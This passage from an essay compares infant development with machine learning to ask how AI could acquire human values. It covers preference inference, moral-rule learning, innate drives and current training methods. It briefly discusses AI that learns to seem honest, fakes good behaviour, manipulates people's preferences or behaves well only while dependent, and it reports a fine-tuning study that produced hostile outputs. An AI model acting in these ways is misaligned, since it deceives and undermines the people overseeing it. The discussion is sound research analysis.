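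The instructions helped the participants by telling them that people might overlook the openings, and the researchers helped the joint method by giving it the two possible ways of seeing the maze. A real street has countless features that a person might ignore, and the method would need a prior over them. Alice's problem is also arguably a missing fact rather than a missing concept, since she knows what an unlocked door is.

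The experiment makes "prerequisite" look too strong if it means that concepts must come first, because the joint method inferred Alice's picture of the maze and her preferences together. The machine's own model of the maze included the unlocked buildings, but it could also represent someone who didn't know about them, so it didn't have to share her picture. Similarly, a machine could have many concepts that people lack, as long as it can also work out which concepts a person is using.

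## What a machine would need to start with to learn human values

The method that worked out Alice's taste in food relied on its designers' assumption that she planned sensibly, apart from perhaps overlooking some doors. Without any assumption about how she planned, no amount of watching her could have shown what she wanted.

A machine could also know what a person wants and do nothing about it. Confidence tricksters, for example, are often good judges of what their victims want. A value prior is built-in structure that favours some interpretations of what people want, or some goals, over others before any evidence. A prior about people's wishes helps a machine understand them, but to make the machine care about them, a designer has to shape its own goals.

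### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour, mistakes included. Together they produce a policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation:

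π = p(R)

An observer sees only a person's behaviour and must infer the planner and the reward from it. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and can predict everything the person will do. Even then, at least three explanations of the behaviour remain. Suppose Alice comes to a street corner and chooses the bakery over the restaurant.

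| Alice's planner | Reward for bakery | Reward for restaurant | Her choice | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Bakery | Take her to the bakery |
| Perverse: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Bakery | Keep her away from the bakery |
| Indifferent: ignores rewards and goes to the bakery | 0 | 0 | Bakery | Nothing makes any difference |

Anyone who knows Alice's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, can construct all three explanations of her behaviour. The first gives a reward of 1 to whatever Alice would do and 0 to everything else, so a rational planner reproduces her behaviour exactly. The second reverses the sign of every reward and uses a perverse planner that picks the lowest, which produces the same behaviour. The third uses an indifferent planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy.

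The learner with the bath toys could have chosen between its last two rules by dropping the eighth toy in the water, but no further observation of Alice can show which of these explanations is right. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is also behaviour, and a perverse Alice who hated bread would say that she loved it.

The formula for a character that jumps walls has the same ambiguity. The chance of a jump depends on β(R − C), where β is the character's reliability, R is the reward and C is the cost. Changing the signs of both β and R − C leaves the product the same, so an observer who concludes that the character likes what it works hard to reach has assumed that β is positive.

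A machine that guesses Alice's values wrongly could do a lot of damage. Its regret is the reward it loses by not following the best possible policy. If it can assume nothing about her planner, then whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue as follows:

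1. Any planner and reward that explain Alice's behaviour are enough to reproduce it. Their program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. The three explanations built from her policy need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Anyone can turn a sensible explanation into its opposite by adding two minus signs, so K(p, R) ≈ K(−p, −R).
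4. A sensible explanation is probably longer than the three absurd ones, because it has to describe how people go wrong.

The paper proves the second and third steps for any reasonable programming language, but only argues for the fourth. In one experiment it cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of people's behavior has to include the size of every such bias and settle questions on which people disagree, such as which choices are rational.

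Program length depends on the programming language, much as the simplicity of "green" and "grue" depends on vocabulary. Somebody could design a language in which the right explanation of human behaviour is the shortest, but they would have to know that explanation first.

### Assumptions about goals and mistakes

A machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. It can't learn these from observation alone. The most common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the better option and their errors are random. This rules out the perverse Alice, but it fails when people keep making the same mistake, because the machine then takes the mistake for a preference, as the standard method did when Alice kept going to the restaurant.

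Other researchers have built particular weaknesses, such as short-sighted planning, into their model of a person, and inferred those weaknesses and the person's preferences together. This works only for the weaknesses they included. A more flexible approach starts from noisy rationality, the assumption that people tend to choose what they prefer but make random errors, and adjusts the model of planning to fit what people do.

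A machine might also learn what a person wants by examining the reasoning in their brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet at poker. In one version, she wants to win, and she calls because she estimates from the cards that her chance of winning is above half. In the other, she is attracted to Bob and wants him to win, and she calls because she judges from his confident manner that her chance is below half. She acts the same way in both versions, but reading her reasoning would reveal what she wanted. However, the reader would need to know which part of Alice's brain represents her chance of winning, which isn't labeled in the brain itself.

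People often agree when they infer each other's goals. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that they did not learn from observation. Infants who expect efficient action at six months seem to have a prior of this kind. But a child also knows what it is like to want something and reach for it clumsily, and could assume that others work the same way. A machine that has never wanted anything can't draw on such experience.

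A machine can learn from the explanations people give of one another's behaviour. Human writing is full of them, and a language model that has learned to predict this writing will produce similar ones, such as that Alice went to the bakery because she wanted bread. The theorem still applies, since writing is behaviour too. But a designer who accepts such explanations as mostly correct has made the necessary assumption without having to program a theory of human error. The machine then inherits the explainers' disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts.

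Even with the right reward function, a machine that only maximises Alice's reward can often do better by taking decisions away from her, because people plan imperfectly. If it assigns some probability to a changed Alice's preferences being her real ones, it may also gain by changing her into someone easier to please. The formal model includes nothing about self-determination that would count against either action.

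### Three accounts of how people come to have values

People sometimes come to care about one another, so a designer might learn from their development how to build a machine that cares. Researchers disagree about what children start with.

| Account | What people start with | What a designer would build |
|---|---|---|
| Moral grammar | Rules for analysing acts and judging them | A program that separates means, ends and side effects, then applies the rules |
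| Learned norms | General ways of learning, including from other people's experience | A general learner, with examples of what people forbid |
| Innate drives | Rewards that simple signs of other people set off | A reward function that responds to people's feelings and approval |

### Moral grammar

Most people think it is permissible for a bystander to turn a runaway train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Most also think it is wrong for him to save the five by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the train's path. Each action kills one person and saves five, and few people can say exactly why they judge the two differently.

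In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), John Mikhail, a legal scholar, explains such judgements by analogy with Chomsky's theory of language:

1. Two legal rules account for a very large class of these cases. One forbids intentional battery, which is harmful contact that the victim has not agreed to. The other, the principle of double effect, sometimes allows harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it.
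2. To apply the rules, people must analyse an act into ends, means and side effects without noticing that they do so.
3. Children make judgements of this kind early, and adults don't teach them the distinctions.
4. The rules, or something that generates them, are therefore innate.

Mikhail seems right that the evidence from psychology, linguistics, anthropology and neuroscience offers "at least modest support" for an innate moral faculty, and that none of it is conclusive. The first two steps explain a striking pattern with a very simple theory, but they describe what adults know without explaining how they came to know it. The case for innateness therefore depends on the third step, a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument like those about language.

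*John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* also objects that Mikhail has not shown that the mental processes he describes generate an "ought". A law student can classify an act as battery without thinking it wrong. Similarly, a machine with Mikhail's rules might predict human verdicts very well, but its designer would still have to give it a reason to respect them.

### Learning rules from a few violations

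The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks children have enough evidence to learn these distinctions. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues take the size principle that let children narrow a new word from "dog" to "Dalmatian" and apply it to moral rules. Suppose a child hears adults object whenever somebody breaks a promise. The rule might forbid only breaking promises, or also letting other people break theirs. If the broader rule covers twice as many possible violations, each example of someone breaking a promise favours the narrower rule by 2 to 1, and four examples together favour it by 16 to 1.

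The same reasoning could produce the principle of double effect. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives the example of two pupils who each make a classmate cry, one on purpose to create a diversion and the other as a side effect of setting off the fire alarm. Harms that people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a learner who hears only about intended harm should settle on the narrower rule, which forbids only intended harm.

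*Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments showing that people generalise narrowly. Participants who saw examples of someone causing an outcome extended the rule to other ways of causing it, but not to failing to prevent it. One example was enough. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) propose that people have learned an overhypothesis from the many rules they already know, most of which forbid acts, though the speed of learning might also suggest an innate bias.

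To test this, researchers first taught participants some unusual rules. People who had learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule forbade allowing things too. Three such rules had more effect than one. In a third study, learning laws that punished accidents made people more likely to think a new rule punished them too. The bias therefore responds to evidence within minutes. These results don't show whether it is innate or learned, because an innate prior could also shift after three exceptions in a row.

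Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, asked whom people think a rule covers. They showed 480 adults and 120 children violations of a new rule, drawn from one of two unfamiliar groups. Adults and children of seven or eight used this statistical evidence to judge whether the rule applied only to that group or to others as well. Children of five or six mostly applied it to everyone, whatever they had seen. Adults and children also judged that the rule applied to everyone more often than a Bayesian model with no initial preference predicted.

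That fits poorly with theories in which children start with a tribal bias. It also fits a little poorly with Nichols's account, since the youngest children had a firm expectation and did not adjust it to the statistics. Children can use the size principle only to choose among rules they can already represent. A child who couldn't distinguish doing from allowing, or intended from unintended harm, would have no narrow rule to prefer. Nativists could give up innate rules and still argue for innate concepts for describing acts, and infants' early grasp of goals is some evidence for these.

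May argues that the theory must explain broad rules as well as narrow ones, because many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays. He also worries that the evidence in these models is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, since societies can be wrong. His example is the rapid change in American attitudes towards gay people across age groups and religions. He thinks many people loved a friend or relative who then came out, and could not reconcile that love with what they had believed. A machine that inferred rules only from other people's objections would have learned the old rule and kept it until the objections changed.

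Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, describes a kind of learning that could enable a learner to criticise the rules. Rats at a fork in a maze show brain activity that represents each path ahead in turn, as though they were trying out the options. Railton thinks that people similarly simulate what an act would be like for everyone it affects, and so build a model of benefit and harm that isn't tied to their own point of view. This needs no innate moral faculty and doesn't depend on the community's approval.

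Railton accepts that any learner needs some unlearned dispositions. A very important one here is that people usually find it unpleasant to imagine someone else's pain. A machine could simulate that pain accurately without being troubled by it. It can learn through general learning that someone is suffering, but it needs something else to make it treat that suffering as a reason against a plan.

### What a genome can point to

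Evolution might have solved this by wiring the brain to reward thoughts of helping friends. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who developed the idea in discussions with Quintin Pope, thinks that it could not have. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) sets out the argument:

1. The cortex probably starts with random connections and learns its concepts from experience.
2. Where a concept such as "friend" or "death" ends up in the brain, and in what code, therefore varies and is hard to predict.
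3. Genes specify circuits in advance, so they can connect a reward only to signals whose location is predictable, such as those from the eye.
4. Genes therefore can't directly reward thoughts about helping friends or punish thoughts about cheating on a partner. Such values must grow out of simpler circuits and learning.

Zador's genomic bottleneck is the limit on how much information a genome can hold. Turner's argument would apply to a genome of any size, because it concerns whether a genome can refer to concepts the brain hasn't learned yet. Engineers who want an AI to value trees have the same problem, because before training they can't write code that will find the AI's concept of a tree.

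Turner's evidence for the second step includes people born blind, whose brains assign functions to regions quite differently. A circuit wired to detect the idea of a person at its location in sighted people's brains would miss it in blind people, yet blind people care about others. This is good evidence against that simple mechanism. Turner allows that evolution might have found a cleverer mechanism, but in August 2022 he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 3 per cent.

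That figure looks too confident, because the first step assumes an answer to the dispute about infants. If Spelke is right that babies start with systems for agents and social beings, then those ideas have locations in the brain that genes could use from birth. In the two-month-olds who were scanned, patterns of brain activity also distinguished animals from inanimate things in the same region as in adults, so some categories do end up in predictable places. Neither point explains how genes could locate an idea as abstract as cheating on a partner.

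A commenter on Turner's post argues that evolution linked learned concepts to innate drives indirectly. Circuits for fear and hunger are older than the cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting their signals, so its concepts of dangerous things are tied to fear from the start. For example, the thought of an armed stranger makes the heart race, even though the concept of a gun isn't encoded in the genome.

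### Drives that train a learned mind

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has turned this idea into a detailed hypothesis. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts more or less blank, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes specify in detail. The steering subsystem supplies rewards, much as a programmer supplies them to a machine that learns by trial and reward. It could attach a reward to a learned concept in four stages:

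1. Crude detectors respond to simple cues. One reacts to anything that scuttles like a spider, and others to faces, voices and the way people walk.
2. A learning system finds out which thoughts tend to accompany each reaction. After that the thought alone is enough, so a person shudders on hearing that there is a spider behind them.
3. The detectors also seize attention. Someone who was daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared therefore learns to fear spiders and not the singer.
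4. When the detectors for people fire, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. Any feeling that the cortex produces at that moment then counts as the other person's.

The last stage would let an innate circuit reward someone for a friend's pleasure, even though no gene contains the idea of a friend. Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want approval. When someone turns to look at you, their feelings are often about you, so the circuit rewards you when they are pleased.

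Byrnes is very sure of the first two stages, fairly confident of the other two and much less sure of the specific social circuits. The strength of the evidence roughly matches these levels of confidence. Nearly all animals behave differently towards their own kind, so they need some way to detect them, and newborns' attention to faces is consistent with a crude detector below the cortex. The proposed circuit for sympathy is a guess that fits what is known, but nobody has found its cells. Byrnes suggests tracing where the brain's face detector sends its signals.

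For a designer, this account has the great merit of dealing with motivation. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes works out what a machine would need: concepts of human emotions that its designers can identify, detectors that bring those concepts into play around people, and a reward that depends on them. He sees several ways for this to go wrong:

- If the machine craves approval, it may learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest is what people react to.
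- If sympathy is too strong, the machine may try to keep everyone blissful whether they like it or not. If it is too weak, it does nothing. Nobody knows the right setting.
- The machine may meet situations unlike anything in human life, including having far more power than the people around it.

Another problem is that, on Byrnes's own theory, the circuit that produces compassion for people we like also produces spite towards people we hate, and a designer would want only the compassion. Byrnes hopes that somebody will find a more elegant plan.

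### What companies do now

The companies that make language models build in none of this. They pretrain a model on a vast amount of human text, then adjust it with feedback. People compare its answers, or another model compares them using written principles, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Pretraining supplies most of the model's information about human values, and the feedback is supposed to make it act on those values.

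This is roughly the learned-norms account with a reward added, and the planner-reward problem also applies to the feedback. A rater who prefers a flattering wrong answer either wants flattery or has made a mistake. The rating is the same in both cases, so ratings alone give a model no basis for favouring the second explanation. Written principles help because they can explicitly state the normative assumption that accuracy matters more than pleasing the reader.

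Byrnes doubts that ordinary reward can produce real concern for rules. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he argues that if an owner rewards a robot when he sees it obey, the robot will come to want him to see it obeying. But he accepts that language models are partly an exception, because they imitate people who take pride in following rules and so behave to some extent as if they did too. He leaves open whether this will last as models become more capable.

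An experiment that Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026 suggests that such values generalize widely but are easy to undo. The researchers trained GPT-4o, which already had the usual safety training, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code. In some models the share reached half. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

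The control suggests that the model learned more about what sort of assistant it was supposed to be than about code. In Bayesian terms, it formed an overhypothesis about its own conduct from a single kind of example. This could be useful, because good examples might generalize just as broadly. But the chicks that saw thousands of misleading events still expected hidden objects to persist, while this model's good behaviour broke down after a few thousand examples on one subject. The researchers did have to train it deliberately on bad material, and newer models may be more robust than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

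A stronger value prior would make a model harder to corrupt and harder to correct if its designers chose the prior badly. The prior does not have to be human either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it meets, whatever concepts lie behind them. This requirement is weaker than sharing people's values, but it is hard to check in advance. The essay concedes that the weaker requirement gives no extra reassurance about models that fake good behaviour.

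### Maternal instincts and hard-wired objectives

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed that developers give AI something like "maternal instincts", so that it still cares about people when it no longer needs them. He expects machines to become more intelligent than people and thinks attempts to keep them submissive will fail. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how, technically, to give AI such instincts.

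The proposal at least addresses motivation, the right half of the problem, because a mother wants to provide what she knows her baby needs. But parental care is less reliable than the comparison suggests. In *What can we learn from parent-child-alignment for AI*, a father writes that he would usually put his children's interests before his own, but that countless parents neglect or abuse theirs. Mothers also constantly overrule their babies, and adults may not want a machine to overrule them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, rejected Hinton's framing and said that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency.

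Turner raises a more technical objection. If genes can't refer to "my child's welfare", parental instincts have to rely on cues such as a cry or an open mouth, which others can exploit. Reed warblers, for example, will feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size. A machine with instincts of this sort might put great effort into caring for whatever looked and sounded most like a person in need.

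LeCun replied that Hinton was describing a simplified version of LeCun's own plan. LeCun wants to hard-wire AI systems so that they can act only to complete objectives people give them, within fixed limits he calls guardrails. The main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, with many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He compares the guardrails to animals' drives. A design he published in 2022 shows how this might work. A module that training can't alter calculates a score for how bad a situation is. A second module learns to predict these scores further ahead, and the machine uses its world model to search for the actions with the lowest total score.

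Unlike feedback after pretraining, this would make the objective part of every decision, and the machine couldn't unlearn it. But as Byrnes points out, a machine of this general type will have no drive for approval or sympathy unless its programmers write one, and they don't yet know how. Some guardrails are much harder to write than others. A car's sensors can detect pedestrians well enough to support a rule against hitting them, but a rule about empathy has to refer to what people feel, which the machine represents, if at all, in concepts it has learned for itself.

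Engineers have an advantage over a genome because they can train the world model first, search it for something that tracks human distress, and only then connect the cost to it. They can also test the result on many copies before releasing any. But the connection may not hold, because the machine's concepts will change as it keeps learning. And a planner that searches thousands of possible actions for the lowest cost will tend to find the ones where the distress detector is wrong.

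## Where the comparison between infants and machines fails

Many arguments about what to build into learning machines are based on infancy, just as Hinton's idea of maternal instincts for AI and Byrnes's idea of social drives are based on family life. Researchers can draw conclusions about machines from infants, or the reverse, only if the two have similar starting points, input and ways of learning, and if the measures mean the same thing for both. If a baby passes a test that a model fails, and the two differ in all four respects, researchers cannot tell which difference is responsible.

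### Words heard and hours seen

*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes the densest record so far of what young children hear. Cameras and microphones in 15 American homes with 17 infants recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day, for a median of 944 days. For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) counted the words spoken near eight of the infants. For sight, *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) assumes ten waking hours a day and a new object every ten seconds.

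| | Child | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 6 to 27 million words, in 495 to 990 days | Hundreds of billions of tokens (words or parts of words) for a language model |
| Hours of sight | About 3,650 in a year | Over 1.7 million hours of video for V-JEPA 2 |
| Objects seen | About 1.3 million in a year | About 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet's usual training set |

The claim that children need far less data than machines is strongest for language. Even 200 billion tokens would be roughly 7,000 to 33,000 times as much language as these children heard at home, and training data can run to trillions of word combinations, according to Scientific American. The ratio for hours of sight is in the hundreds. The difference disappears if we count objects, although a network usually goes through the same photographs many times.

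Babies also don't take in everything a camera records. In *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, Mohapatra (2026) turned measurements of infants' senses into filters for each age and trained small prediction networks on the filtered input. At the newborn stage, the network's features contained no usable information about where a toy was (an R² of 0.00, where 1 is perfect). A network trained directly on the same input reached 0.57. A blurred picture can therefore contain information that a learner of this kind doesn't extract, which a count of hours doesn't measure.

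A baby also chooses much of what it sees. Psychologist Laura Schulz points out in an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences (2025) that babies decide what to look at and for how long. Caregivers supply much of the rest, partly in response to the baby. By five months, babies make sounds specifically to get adults to answer, according to *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents* (Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu, 2025).

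Engineers collect and filter a model's data and decide what it should learn from each part. A model trained on head-camera video receives the results of a child's choices but makes no choices itself. The video may show a spoon falling, but not that the child let go to find out what would happen. Dupoux and colleagues note that systems that only observe have trouble distinguishing causes from correlations.

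### Learning one day at a time

Engineers often shuffle a model's data and go through it several times. As Raviv and colleagues point out, this would be like a child repeatedly reliving its first three years in random order. They built a learner that follows a child's schedule more closely:

1. A program transcribes the speech near the child, and another reads the transcripts aloud in a clear voice.
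2. An encoder, starting from random connections, learns to turn this audio into a series of speech units, each 20 milliseconds long.
3. A decoder learns to predict the next unit. When it can reliably predict a sequence, the sequence goes into a dictionary.
4. The learner receives each day's speech in its original order. At the end of the day it also replays some earlier speech, mostly from recent days.

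The learner started with no knowledge of speech sounds or word boundaries. Over a simulated year, its units came to match English speech sounds more closely, and it went on to learn thousands of words. Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026), writing for the Russian science magazine N + 1, reports that models without replay struggled to learn words even when they heard plenty of speech. Models that received only part of a child's recordings also learned far fewer words.

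The dictionary grew at about the same rate as the child's own vocabulary, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Raviv and colleagues account for differences between children by adjusting three settings, including the amount of replay. Only two numbers describe each child's learning curve: the age at which the child knew half the words on a standard list, and how steeply the child's vocabulary grew. A good match is therefore not very surprising. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) makes the more general point that similar learning curves don't establish that two learners change by the same mechanism.

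### Is pretraining more like evolution or infancy?

A foundation model is a large network that engineers pretrain on a great deal of unlabelled data and then adapt to many tasks. Cusack and colleagues propose that babies spend their long helpless period learning one:

1. Human newborns' brains are not unusually immature. On a timeline of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammals, human birth comes relatively late.
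2. From the start, newborns' senses deliver plenty of information, but newborns can do little with it.
3. In machines, learning general features first makes later tasks easier to learn. Simulated agents trained only to run, for example, had to start again to learn another movement. Agents that first learned by watching could adapt to many.
4. Human infants may therefore remain helpless for so long because they too benefit from learning general features first.

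*BabyVLM-V2* (2025) supports the third step on a small scale. Its pretrained "baby model" did better on later tasks than the same model without pretraining, especially when those tasks had little data. But a long helpless period could help learning without having evolved to do so. Cusack and colleagues acknowledge that macaques seem to represent what they see much as people do, despite a shorter helpless period, and that walking on two legs may explain some of the delay.

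Zettersten and colleagues agree that babies learn from statistical patterns, but reject the idea that this learning is at first disconnected from action. They point out that newborns learn the effects of their own movements, and that the sticky mittens changed what three-month-olds expected of other people's reaches. They add that babies who walk earlier tend to talk earlier, whereas a shorter period of pretraining should put them at a disadvantage. This last argument is less convincing, because some babies may mature faster in every way. But the evidence that babies learn by acting is strong enough to make a purely passive first stage unlikely.

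Evolution is also a poor match for pretraining. According to MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas, whatever evolution did to prepare infants for learning had very little to do with language, whereas a language model learns mostly from language.

| | Evolution | Infancy | Pretraining a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes, over many generations | One brain | One network |
| Starting point | Earlier genomes | A brain that has already developed before birth | Usually random connections |
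| Source of information | Which animals survive and reproduce | The senses and the child's own actions | Mostly text, written largely by adults |

Zador's two loops of learning suggest that pretraining does part of what evolution does and part of what infancy does. It also gives the network the results of centuries of human culture, which neither evolution nor infancy provides. We therefore can't use a delay in infant development to judge how long pretraining should take, or the reverse.

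Vision researchers can at least make the starting points more alike. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) argues that brains and machines are hard to compare because brains learn from waves of activity in the retina before birth. Its solution is to train networks in simulated prenatal conditions too. This makes comparisons fairer, but it also gives the network part of a newborn animal's preparation.

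### Proving theorems before tracking hidden objects

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's language model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, the proof was certified by the community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. A month earlier, Xie and Alanwar had reported that the video model V-JEPA 2 usually loses track of a hidden ball in under a second.

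Claude and V-JEPA 2 are different systems, so comparing them doesn't show that a single machine can prove theorems but not follow a ball. Kimi K3 is a better example of uneven ability in one model, because it designed a chip but did poorly on simple perception. Claude became good at mathematics without first learning about objects by watching and handling them, so that stage isn't necessary for every kind of competence. But it learned from the mathematics of people who had learned about objects that way as infants, so the proof doesn't show that mathematics could have arisen without anyone who understood objects first.

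Joshua Tenenbaum says in the MIT article, "Today's AI can start very dumb and become very smart." He says children are intelligent about simple things first and build on them. He wants machines to develop in the same way so that their abilities have no radical gaps. This aim is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that every capable machine has to develop that way.

Machines and children sometimes learn in a similar order. Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues found that word-level representations appear in some brain areas only in older participants, and that language models go through a similar progression during training. Following an infant's order may also help a machine that could learn without it. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) compares a model that learned to tell what is animate before learning to predict behaviour with one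 that learned both together. The model that learned animacy first reached higher accuracy with less data.

### Exploring while someone else pays the bills

Babies need food, warmth and comfort, and for years they depend on particular people to provide them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks this care makes a special kind of learning possible. UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking* summarises her view that exploring the world and pursuing a goal are different kinds of intelligence that trade off against each other. Children specialise in exploring, and older people often help by caring for them and passing on knowledge. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, she calls childhood "a protected period of broad, high-temperature search".

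The temperature comes from simulated annealing, a method of searching for good solutions by trying changes. The program keeps every change that makes the solution better. If a change makes it worse by an amount Δ, the program keeps it with probability

P = e^(−Δ/T)

where T is the temperature. A change that is worse by 1 has a 61 per cent chance of surviving at a temperature of 2, but less than 1 per cent at 0.2. The program starts hot, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent solution, and then cools down. On Conversations with Tyler (2025), Gopnik describes her two-year-old son with an avocado and a spoon. He banged the spoon on the avocado and turned things over, and often got nothing to eat. He could afford to do this because somebody else would feed him.

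She thinks language models have no such childhood. She told an audience in Los Angeles in 2026 that they are a "cultural technology", like printing or libraries, which combines what people have already discovered. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she also said that four-year-olds are incredibly good at thinking of something new, while large models are "terrible" at it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against her claim about large models, at least in mathematics.

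When someone asked Gopnik what would change her mind, she described a system that explored the physical world by itself and changed what it thought as a result. Kimi K3 did part of this when it tested its own chip design, but it worked on a computer, and today's models generally don't keep learning after release. A robot that learned how an unfamiliar kitchen works by trying things, and still remembered a week later, would be much stronger evidence against her. If the robot also needed no long protected period, that would count against her explanation of childhood. So would recordings showing that children learn no more from play than they would from random movement, but she expects play to be more systematic than it looks.

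Engineers can easily copy some of the protection that caregivers provide, because a simulated robot can fall a million times without getting hurt. A baby's reasons for learning are harder to copy. Zettersten and colleagues note that babies want to communicate and rarely set out to learn words, which helps explain why "bye-bye" and "uh-oh" are often among their first words.

Babies might also learn about relationships by depending on others. Aydin and Carpendale (2026), in *Relationships do not depend on prior knowledge, instead knowledge develops within relationships*, argue that an understanding of relationships isn't innate but develops gradually through interaction. If they are right, a language model can't gain this understanding the way a baby does, though it can learn a lot about relationships from what people write. Solid evidence that newborns already understand relationships would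 count against their view, but the newborn studies of helping don't provide it, because a preference for certain kinds of movement could explain the results.

### The same score for different reasons

Even when a baby and a model get the same score, researchers may be measuring different things. Raviv and colleagues count a word as learned when their model can predict its sequence of sounds, or when a caregiver reports that a child knows it. The model could therefore learn "bye-bye" without connecting it to somebody leaving, and its vocabulary could still grow at the same rate as the child's.

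A model's close match with the brain does not show that it learned as infants do. In the comparison by Aw and colleagues, V-JEPA 2 went from the best match with higher visual areas to the worst after training on children's video.

Futrell and Mahowald discuss a similar objection to using language models to study how people process sentences, namely that a model can solve the same problem as a person by a different procedure. They reply that language models are useful as "model systems", which show one way of learning something and so suggest how a brain might do it. This use is sensible, provided researchers then test the suggestion on people.

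### Inferences that survive

Existence proofs remain valid despite all these differences because they require only that some learner succeed under known conditions. Raviv and colleagues' model shows that a learner can discover words in a child's everyday language without built-in knowledge of any. The researchers replaced the original noisy sound with clean speech, however, so the result doesn't show that a learner could do this from the original sound. Commenting on an earlier model trained on one child's video, the psycholinguist Evan Kidd says only that infants "may not necessarily need" many specialised mechanisms to begin learning words, in Science News' *How do babies learn words?* Children are an existence proof for engineers too. They show that a learner can acquire a language from tens of millions of words, though it may need a brain that evolution has prepared.

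Infants are also a good source of hypotheses about useful biases. *A promise of LLMs* explains that researchers can add a constraint to a model's architecture or training objective and measure its effect on what the model learns. Researchers can't do this with infants. If teaching a model about animate things first helps it predict behaviour, an engineer can use that result whether or not infants learn in the same order.

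Tests designed for infants transfer well to machines because they don't require subjects to explain their answers. The MIT article describes a competition to build machines with an infant's common sense, in which a model that combined inverse planning with a neural network succeeded on 98 per cent of tasks. But a machine may find shortcuts that a baby wouldn't, so researchers need new controls, such as the falling sphere that stops in mid-air.

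### Inferences that fail

The Riemann proof shows that a capable machine may not need every ability infants have. A model's success without some built-in structure also doesn't show that babies are born without it.

Children's developmental timetables don't apply to models either. A model can be better than most adults at one task and worse than a toddler at another, so no single age describes it. Its next ability depends on its data, design and training. Saying that a model has the mind of a two-year-old is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the model will next acquire the abilities of a three-year-old.

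The least safe inference from infants to machines is that a model will treat people well because it passes moral tests designed for infants. Children usually learn to treat people well while they are small, dependent and unable to do much damage, and adults have years to correct them. A model could pass every test of whether infants prefer helpers without such an upbringing, and it might already be able to break into computer systems. A simulated childhood wouldn't resolve this, because the model might learn to behave well only while it depends on people. The lack of a childhood doesn't prove that a model will be dangerous, but people deciding whether to trust it need evidence of how it behaves when it can do harm and no longer needs their help.
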